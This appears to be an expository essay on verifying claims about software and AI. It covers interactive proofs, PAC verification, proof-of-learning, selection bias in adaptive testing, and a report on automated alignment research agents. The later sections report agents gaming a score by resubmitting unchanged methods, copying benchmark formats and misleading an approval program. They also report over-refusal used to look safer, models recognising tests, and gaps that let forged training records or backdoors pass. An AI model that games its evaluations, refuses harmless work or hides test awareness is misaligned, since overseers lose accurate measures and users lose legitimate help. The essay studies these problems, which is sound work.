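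Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a checker with very little. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines such a proof by two error rates:

- The completeness error c is the largest chance that an honest prover fails to convince the checker of a true claim.
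- The soundness error s is the largest chance that any prover, however dishonest, convinces the checker of a false one.

A checker that is sound in the earlier sense has s = 0. Interactive proofs usually allow a tiny positive s because the checker relies on random choices.

The sumcheck protocol is for claims about the sum of a polynomial's values when every variable is 0 or 1. Take

g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + y

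Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the sum is 7. Suppose a dishonest manufacturer claims the sum is 8. Here the regulator could add the four values, but with 80 variables there would be 2⁸⁰ of them. Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

The regulator first asks for the polynomial in x that equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct answer is x² + 4x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 6 = 7. Sending it would expose the manufacturer's false claim of 8, so the manufacturer sends x² + 5x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 1 + 7 = 8.

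The regulator now picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial it received gives 51 at x = 5, so the manufacturer has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 51. The true sum is 46, so the manufacturer is still defending a false claim, but this one has only one variable.

Next the regulator asks for the polynomial in y that equals g(5, y). The correct answer is 26y + 10, which equals 10 at y = 0 and 36 at y = 1. The manufacturer needs these two values to sum to 51, so it sends 31y + 10, which has values 10 and 41. The regulator picks a random number for y, say 2, for which the manufacturer's polynomial gives 72. It then calculates g(5, 2) itself, gets 62, and rejects the claim.

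The manufacturer escapes detection only if the regulator picks a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two numbers, and two of degree 1 at no more than one. The chance of escape is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3 per cent. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁸.

This limit holds for every prover, whereas nobody knows how often a search could get a false proof past Lean's kernel. Even ten thousand attempts would raise the chance of a false acceptance to only about 10⁻¹⁴. But the questions must be unpredictable. If the manufacturer knew that the regulator would pick 5, it could send a polynomial that is correct at 5 and wrong elsewhere, so the source of the random numbers is part of the trusted base.

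With n variables, the regulator asks n questions and calculates g once. This is enough to check that a logical formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone can turn the formula into a polynomial that is 1 for assignments that satisfy it and 0 for the others, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum over all assignments is 0. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short interactive proof, even though some have no short fixed certificate if NP and coNP differ. Adi Shamir proved a more general result in 1992, that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. *State of the Art Report* (2023) summarises this result.

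In principle, then, a regulator could check the dose limit for all 2⁸⁰ readings with a manageable number of questions, but an honest manufacturer might have to add up 2⁸⁰ values to answer them. The approach becomes practical when the prover can use the structure of the problem to avoid most of that work. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that explores the states a system can reach) that certifies its answers interactively.

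### Checking that a learned rule is close to the best

Suppose the pump also has an alarm that predicts whether a patient's glucose will fall dangerously low within the hour. The manufacturer trained it on a lot of patient data and claims that no alarm of the same kind would be much more accurate. The regulator has only a little data of its own. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask when that is enough to check such a claim.

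They call the task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of learning from examples. Let H be a class of rules, L(h) the rate at which rule h makes wrong predictions, and L(H) the lowest error rate that rules in H can achieve. The regulator wants to accept a rule h only if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

An honest manufacturer should succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one should almost never get a worse rule accepted, even if it has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the patients.

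The regulator can easily estimate L(h) by trying the rule on its own patients. The number of patients it needs depends on ε but not on how complicated H is. If some rule in H is known to be perfect, L(H) is zero and this test is sufficient. Learning such a rule can take far more data, because the amount grows with the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that rules in H can label in every possible way.

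Usually no rule is perfect. An alarm that is wrong 15 per cent of the time might be close to the best rule in H or much worse than it. Showing that no rule in H does much better means proving a claim about every rule in H, which may be infinite, and the regulator cannot try them all.

For simple classes the manufacturer can supply a short certificate. Suppose every rule in H sounds the alarm when the reading is below some threshold, and the manufacturer chose 80. The regulator needs to measure only two frequencies in its data. False alarms, with a reading below 80 and no fall afterwards, make up 6 per cent of cases, and missed falls, with a reading of 80 or more, make up another 6 per cent. Any higher threshold would still produce all of these false alarms, and any lower one would still miss all of these falls. So, apart from sampling error, every rule in H is wrong at least 6 per cent of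 the time, and the manufacturer's rule, which is wrong 12 per cent of the time, has at most twice the error rate of the best rule.

### When checking needs less data than learning

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for rules built from many thresholds, a single message from the prover lets the checker use far fewer samples than learning takes. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, improved on a related result for rules that answer "yes" inside any of d intervals. The number of samples their checker needs grows with √d, while the number needed for learning grows with d. Their protocol also guarantees an error rate close to the best possible, whereas the earlier one guaranteed only about twice the best. In exchange, the honest prover needs more data, an amount that grows roughly with d².

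Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no class allows a larger saving, because the checker always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. Their proof compares two situations with d possible inputs. In one, every label is a fair coin toss, so no rule can beat 50 per cent. In the other, each input's label leans slightly towards yes or no, so a good rule can beat 50 per cent. A dishonest prover can claim that the labels are fair when they are not. A single label per input looks like a coin toss in both situations, so the checker gets evidence only when an input repeats, which first happens after about √d draws.

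Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which checking takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses this result to show that testing whether data come from a stated distribution can take just as many samples.

The checker can also sometimes use data that is easier to get. The learner may need to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the checker needs only random labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol of this kind for functions that are sums of a few simple wave-like patterns. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the amount of data the checker needs. For functions that depend on only k of their n inputs, the checker needs on the order of 2ᵏ random examples, however large n is. The paper also gives a protocol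 for a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone.

Gur and colleagues found that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the √d limit, because in their setting each input has one fixed label, while Mutreja and Shafer's proof uses labels that vary from one draw to the next.

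Most of the results by Gur and colleagues also assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is never true of patients. Neither their protocols nor those for intervals apply to large neural networks, for which nobody knows how to calculate the best achievable error rate. Mutreja and Shafer therefore suggest a more practical standard, in which the checker accepts a rule about as good as the one a specified algorithm would have produced.

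PAC verification avoids relying on the manufacturer's data, which might be unrepresentative or invented. The regulator's data must come from the patients who will use the pump, and must not have influenced the rule. Even then, an accepted alarm may be unsafe, because a rule that misses 6 per cent of dangerous falls can pass if the best rule in H also misses 6 per cent.

### Models that prove each answer

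A low error rate does not show whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models that give an answer and then prove it to a checker. People write the checker and prove a bound on its soundness error s that holds for each answer, whatever model gave it.

Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability, β, as the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer to an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. The model answers correctly at a rate of at least β − s, where s is the checker's limit on the probability of accepting a wrong answer. Researchers estimate β by testing the model, and it may fall if the input distribution changes. The checker then rejects more answers, but s stays the same.

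Their experiment used greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies two whole numbers, 1 and −1. The checker confirms that

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. So 53 is a common divisor. No larger one exists, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. If the model claimed 51, the checker would find that 51 does not divide 212. If it claimed 1, the division test would succeed, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair of whole numbers could produce 1. For this checker s is zero, and there are no questions to ask, so the proof is an ordinary certificate.

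Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of successful proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones the checker accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes, so the researchers started with a model that could prove some, but fewer than half, of its answers. They also tried adding to the example proofs the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find the two numbers in a proof.

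| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The models trained on intermediate steps proved answers even for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed.

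Almost all the unproved answers of the second model in the table were correct, so rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. For the best model, 4 per cent of answers had no valid proof, and about two thirds of those were right. A user has to discard all the unproved answers or check them another way. An accepted answer is certainly correct, even from the model that could prove only 60 per cent of its answers.

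Amit and colleagues see their reinforcement method as the forerunner of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely to train language models. This training makes accepted answers more common, but it guarantees that an individual answer is correct only if the program that gives the reward is sound and someone also runs it on that answer after training.

The method needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a separate checker for each task, and in these experiments also a separate model. Such a definition exists for dividing whole numbers but not for choosing the right insulin dose. Some researchers therefore train the checker too, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a program can learn from labelled examples to spot faulty steps in written reasoning, with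 an error rate of at most ε on reasoning drawn from the same distribution. This bound is an average over that distribution, but a model optimised to pass the checker will produce reasoning from a different one, concentrated where the checker errs. The usual guarantees also weaken when the checker is a person, because they assume that the checker carries out every step exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies what remains of them when a fallible person reviews a language model's answer.

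### Proving that a training run took place

If nobody can prove much about a finished network, the manufacturer might instead prove how it trained the network. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the network's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training for each, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer can construct records that pass this check with less work than honest training requires.

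*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for scientists who check each other's training runs. Repeating the whole run would not verify it, because honest runs from different random starting weights end with different networks. But a short segment with a known start and known data is repeatable, apart from small differences in rounding. The trainer first posts the dataset, network structure and procedure, then during training records a digital fingerprint of the saved weights in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The checker then repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. As a second test, the checker does a separate training run and compares statistics about the training steps in the two runs.

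If a trainer skipped a fraction f of the run and invented the records, the chance that k random segments all miss the invented part is at most

(1 − f)ᵏ

A checker that tests ten segments has a 35 per cent chance of missing the invented part when it makes up a tenth of the run, and a 0.1 per cent chance when it makes up half. To catch a run with a tenth invented at least 95 per cent of the time, the checker needs 29 segments. Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of small network with up to 500,000 weights. The checks caught every run in which the researchers had corrupted the training data or tampered with the weight updates throughout. The checks accepted 31 to 47 per cent of runs with a tenth invented, and none with half invented. They also rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the network.

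The checker detected forged runs almost entirely by repeating segments of training. The statistical test could not recognise invented runs, because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training. One forged run passed even though the checker had selected a segment that the trainer had only partly computed, because rounding on graphics processors had forced the checker to tolerate large differences for that kind of network.

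The formula also assumes that the trainer cannot see which segments the checker will draw until the whole run is on record. A trainer who tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would usually escape detection, since the chance of drawing that segment was only 1.5 to 12 per cent. The design does not yet require the segments to join up and end at the submitted network, so a trainer could present records of one run and deliver the network from another. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged to survive repetition. Checking one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the network again, mostly because the checker has to do a full run for comparison.

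Cryptography can provide stronger evidence, without the gaps between SciCheck's sampled segments. In principle, a trainer can prove that a stated computation on stated data produced exactly these weights, without revealing the data or the weights. Many such proofs are "arguments", meaning they are sound only against provers with limited computing power, which is a reasonable assumption for a company or an AI system. The computation these proofs require is a serious obstacle for large networks.

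But even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the training happened as declared. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it cannot detect skewed or poor data, and that a network may perform badly even if the data and computation are flawless. Suppose the pump's manufacturer honestly trains a thousand networks from different random starting weights and, by accident or on purpose, chooses the one that gives fourteen units for a rare reading. Every record of that network's training is genuine. SciCheck's log would include each run the manufacturer posted for checking, but not the networks it tried beforehand.

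Evidence about training is still useful for claims about training, such as a claim that the manufacturer used no data from a certain hospital. It can also support a safety claim if the computation it covers includes a sound check of the finished network. For example, the manufacturer could run a proof checker on a certificate for the dose limit and prove cryptographically that the checker accepted it. The regulator would then have good reason to believe the limit without seeing the network's weights or knowing how it was trained.

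## Safety claims selected by search and tested on data

When nobody can prove a safety claim, the manufacturer can offer only test results. A test score is weaker evidence if the search tried many candidates, because the highest score often goes to a lucky one. A proof that a sound checker has accepted is equally strong however many candidates the search tried.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose a search produces a thousand pump controllers, each of which is safe on exactly 90 per cent of inputs. They fail on unrelated inputs, so their scores are independent. The manufacturer tests each one on 100 random inputs. The chances that a given controller is safe on exactly 98, 99 or 100 of them add up to

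0.001623 + 0.000295 + 0.000027 = 0.001945

So a single controller has about one chance in 500 of scoring 98 or more. The chance that at least one of the thousand does is

1 − (1 − 0.001945)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The manufacturer will probably have a controller with an impressive score, though it will be no better than the rest. If the manufacturer had built only one controller, a score of 98 would justify claiming with 95 per cent confidence that it is safe on at least 93 per cent of inputs, but that claim is false for the controller this search selected.

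A standard calculation shows how much allowance to make. Let p be a controller's true safety rate and p̂ its score on n random inputs, as a fraction. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To derive the bound, let D be the number of safe results minus the expected number, np. For any s > 0, the chance that D reaches nt is at most the average of e^(sD), divided by e^(snt). Each independent input contributes a factor of at most e^(s²/8) to that average, so the chance is at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). This is smallest when s = 4t, which gives e^(−2nt²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the chance of an error of at least nt in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

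With k controllers, the chance that at least one score is off by t or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 2k · e^(−2nt²). This step is the union bound. Setting the total to 5 per cent and solving for t gives the margin

t = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

With 100 inputs, the margin is about 14 percentage points for one controller and 23 for a thousand. A score of 98 per cent therefore supports a true rate of at least 84 per cent if one controller was tested, but only 75 per cent if a thousand were. These margins are conservative because they hold for any true rate, even if the controllers' failures are related. The margin grows slowly with the number of controllers, and a search through a million would need 30 points.

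Fresh data removes the penalty. The manufacturer picks the winner, then tests it on 100 new inputs that had no influence on the choice. Only one controller is tested on these inputs, so the margin is 14 points however many the search tried, and the winner will probably score about 90. The regulator needs to know that the inputs were new, but not how many controllers there were.

In the earlier test, 30,000 readings without an overdose ruled out an overdose rate of one in ten thousand. A pump with twice that rate would pass only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if a manufacturer tested a thousand such pumps on the same readings, and their failures were independent of each other, the chance that at least one passed would be about 92 per cent.

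### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The union bound works for a list of candidates fixed before any scores are seen. Most searches use each score to decide what to try next, which can make the selected candidate's score much more misleading than choosing from a fixed list would.

Suppose an alarm has to predict an outcome that is pure chance, so no alarm can be right more than half the time on new patients. A search generates 1,000 alarms that answer at random for each patient, and scores them all on the same 100 patients. It reverses every alarm that scored below 50, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. After the reversals, the alarms are right on about 54 of the 100 patients on average, and the combined alarm is right on about 99. On new patients, the combined alarm is still right only half the time. The search used 1,001 scores, including the combined alarm's, for which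 the union bound seems to allow a margin of 23 points, but the combined alarm's score is about 49 points above its true accuracy.

The calculation fails because the last alarm depends on the earlier scores. A valid union bound must count every alarm the search might have built if those scores had been different. A score on 100 patients can take 101 values, so after nine scores there are 101⁹ possible tenth alarms, about 10¹⁸. Allowing for all of them raises the margin to 48 points after ten rounds.

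*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Kaggle's data-science competitions. Competitors submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on new data, and the results often show that competitors had fitted their models to the first test set using only their scores on it.

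The standard remedy is to collect fresh data for every new analysis, but a thousand analyses would then need a thousand datasets. Dwork and colleagues found that differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, offers protection with less data. An analysis is differentially private if changing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Someone who sees the data only through such an analysis learns about the population but very little about the peculiarities of the sample. Dwork and colleagues proved that whatever this person asks next, the answer in the sample will probably be close to that in the population.

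The simplest method adds random noise to every score. Suppose the search for an alarm uses 10,000 test patients instead of 100. With exact scores, the majority vote appears to be right about 60 per cent of the time. If the organisers add noise of about two percentage points to each score, the search often reverses the wrong alarms, and the vote's real score on the test patients falls to about 52 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 50 per cent.

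If questions are answered with exact averages over n records, the number of adaptive questions that can be answered safely in the worst case grows only in proportion to n. With noise added to the averages, it grows roughly with n², so a thousand records could support on the order of a million questions, ignoring constant factors. A more elaborate method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, but its running time is proportional to the number of different records that could exist, which is 2⁵⁰ for records with 50 yes-or-no entries.

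*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient method can use a sample of n people to answer every sequence of about n³ adaptive questions accurately. In the proof, a hostile questioner knows the population but not which people are in the sample. The questioner identifies one of them with about n² questions, using a code invented to trace pirated films to the customers who leaked them. It then leaves that person out of later questions and repeats this until only a few people in the sample are unidentified. Finally, it asks a question on which those few misrepresent the population.

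In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about n² by using a code that adapts to the answers. Adding noise nearly achieves this limit, so no efficient method can do much better than that in the worst case. Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. Both results also require the number of possible records to grow faster than any power of n. If each record has about n² entries, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

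An ordinary search doesn't try to reconstruct the test set, so it may make far more queries without harm. But a manufacturer could reconstruct it deliberately, and a search rewarded for high scores might find a cruder version of the same attack.

### Whether prediction counts for more than fit

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis predicted them than if someone constructed it to fit them. The answer affects how far one can justify a hypothesis without considering how it was discovered. John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary, and that only the hypothesis, the data and the background knowledge matter. If two scientists propose the same hypothesis, one before an experiment and one after, it implies the same results in both cases, and when each of them proposed it seems irrelevant to whether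 it is true.

An example by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth. Another sees the 99 results first, writes down a sequence that matches them, and adds a guess for the hundredth. Most people would trust only the first person's prediction. Roger White (2003), in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation*, explains this by arguing that a successful prediction is evidence that the person who made it has a reliable way of choosing hypotheses. When someone built the hypothesis to fit the data, a reliable method isn't needed to explain the fit.

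Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, defend a more limited advantage for prediction. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements, but it then overfits by matching their random errors along with any real pattern. A curve fitted to five of the measurements that also predicts the other five has probably not overfitted, so successful prediction is evidence that a hypothesis does not overfit. Prediction may have no further advantage if people can see directly that someone who used all ten measurements guarded against overfitting by penalising complicated curves.

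A calculation shows how much of this is compatible with Keynes. Suppose one controller in a thousand from a search is safe on 98 per cent of inputs and the rest on 90 per cent. A score of exactly 98 out of 100 is about 168 times as likely from a good controller as from an ordinary one. The probability that a controller with this score is good is

168 / (168 + 999) ≈ 14%

This holds whether the manufacturer tested one controller or picked the best of a thousand, so Keynes is right if the regulator already knows the proportion of good controllers. If half were good, the same score would give a 99 per cent probability that the controller is good. White's point about reliability applies when the regulator doesn't know the proportion, as is the case in practice, because the history of the search is often the best evidence about it. For example, if the other 999 controllers all scored close to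 90, good ones are probably rare.

A fresh test helps in either case. If the controller again scores 98 on 100 new inputs, the odds that it is good rise by another factor of 168, which raises the probability from 14 to 97 per cent.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search of this kind for ways to make language models safer. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For each behaviour, the researchers withheld one test from the agents.

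| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the withheld test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback about false assumptions |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Unseen text-based games |
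| Deception | Says what it knows is false when pressured | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal data where it should not | Cases under European data law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices in text adventures |
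| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and submitted the model to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed, combined across the benchmarks so that a method scored zero if any benchmark did not improve. The search was adaptive because all five agents saw every score and built on each other's methods. The program scored roughly 150 methods per failure.

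Chen and colleagues go too far when they write that a method "cannot overfit a benchmark" because the agents never see the test examples. Kaggle's competitors couldn't see the test data either. The team's own experiments show that gains can be specific to one benchmark. When one group of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there, but only 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three groups that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark similarly achieved almost no average improvement on the others.

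Scoring on several benchmarks at once made such narrow fixes less useful. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld test, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods had no real effect. For further testing, the team then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the withheld test. The team recognises that the withheld test was then no longer an independent check, so it used another tool, Petri, as the final test. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and a judge model rates the result. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and conversation length.

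Petri scores also roughly indicate how much the last stage of the search achieved. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a middling method and 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that steady gains look flat when plotted this way. The same pattern could also appear if the top methods ranked highly partly by luck. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

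### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one failure, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The full paper gives 82 per cent for the best deception method.

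The agents could test an idea, see its score and try again, while the human researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results. The AI figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that this inflates it. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap for deception, but the comparison shows what a search with feedback can do, so it doesn't settle whether AI has better ideas. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

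The limits on side effects were loose. The team rejected a method if it significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to trigger rejection. Instruction-following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The paper says the methods "largely" preserve general ability, but the blog version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "largely" when describing the results.

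### Gaming the score

A monitoring program, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and any gain from it would come purely from the selection effect. In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but no detected cheat became a winning method. The monitor could have missed others, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

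A search can also exploit a score without breaking any rule. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, agents worked on ten safety problems together. The easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The highest-scoring model reached 48 on the team's combined measure but refused too much, and the best acceptable model scored 22. Of the 73 models that the team rejected, 69 refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The team had anticipated this and measured refusals from the start; otherwise, it would have selected the model that scored 48.

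In these joint runs, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. It was also the target in the team's most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one brought the model to 65 per cent on the Petri measure, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Without a separate test, nobody can say how much of this improvement would appear outside Petri.

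### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no benchmark can score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

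The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help, but they misjudged what their results justified. In one paper, an agent looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when its data had changed. After trying a few that didn't work, it concluded that no such signal could give an advantage, which the reviewer called a "proof by example". The other paper relied on hand-picked test cases, and its reviewer attributed the results to choices made after the fact.

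Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and they reported negative results. But both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which recommended accepting some early drafts, even though the AI reviewer built into the system never accepted any. Relying on the most favorable of several reviews is another way of selecting on luck.

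The same problem affects claims that an AI system has written a paper good enough for a conference. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the one that gets in. If each weak paper has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one in. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by choosing the questions beforehand and reporting every result.

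Their evidence is also limited because they studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. These results and the work by Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are much better at improving a given score than at judging whether the evidence supports a claim.

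### Failures that fresh data can miss

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of data, even when the data is fresh. As with the 30,000 readings, ruling out a failure rate of one in N takes about 3N cases without a failure. If a pump takes a reading every five minutes, 10,000 patients produce about a billion readings a year. An overdose rate of one in a million would mean roughly a thousand overdoses a year, and ruling it out would take about three million test readings without an overdose. The joint runs on larger models used 548 conversations per model. A model that behaved well in all of them might fail as often as once in every 183 conversations.

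Fresh data can also miss backdoors and other dangers that appear only outside the test. For example, a language model might recognise a test and behave better in it. In the joint runs, Chen and colleagues rejected models that showed more signs of suspecting a test than the original did. But they judged this from what the model wrote, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would have passed this check. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

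If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, testing on fresh data from it repeats the error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest for tasks where people struggle to judge the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. Their agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and more data from the same benchmarks would not reveal it.

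## An agent that trusts its successor only on proof

Chen and colleagues had one AI model improve another and used tests to judge the result. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning agents, have considered a stricter arrangement, in which an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. An early design is the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it had proved that the rewrite was an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses it alongside later work on agents that build successors. In that later work, the successor also acts on proofs, and the agent has to trust those proofs before they are written.

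### What the agent has to prove

Suppose the insulin pump contains an agent A, which reasons in a formal theory T such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of S(b), the statement that b is safe. The manufacturer offers a replacement, B, which finds proofs faster but uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Installing B is also an action, so A must first find a proof in T that installing B is safe.

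A cannot get this proof by working out every dose B will give, because it would then already be as capable as B. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, violates the principle, so they study agents that reason about their successors by formal proof.

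A has to argue in general terms. Whatever dose b the successor gives, it will first have proved S(b) in T, and so b is safe. The last step of this argument assumes that if T proves S(b), then S(b) is true. Logicians write □P for "T proves P", so A needs

□S(b) → S(b)

for every action b. Statements of this form are called reflection principles. They look harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes them, but T can rarely prove them.

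Suppose b is a dose of fourteen units, and A has already proved that this dose is unsafe. To conclude that B will never give it, A must also prove that T contains no proof that the dose is safe. Such a proof would make T inconsistent, so A would have to prove in T that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic.

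### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The argument uses three facts about provability in T:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because checking a finished proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y.
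- T proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact expressed inside T.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves this sentence, then P". Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → P), because L is equivalent to □L → P
2. □L → □□L, by the third fact
3. □L → □P, from lines 1 and 2
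4. □L → P, from line 3 and the assumption
5. L, because L is equivalent to line 4
6. □L, because T has just proved L
7. P, from lines 4 and 6

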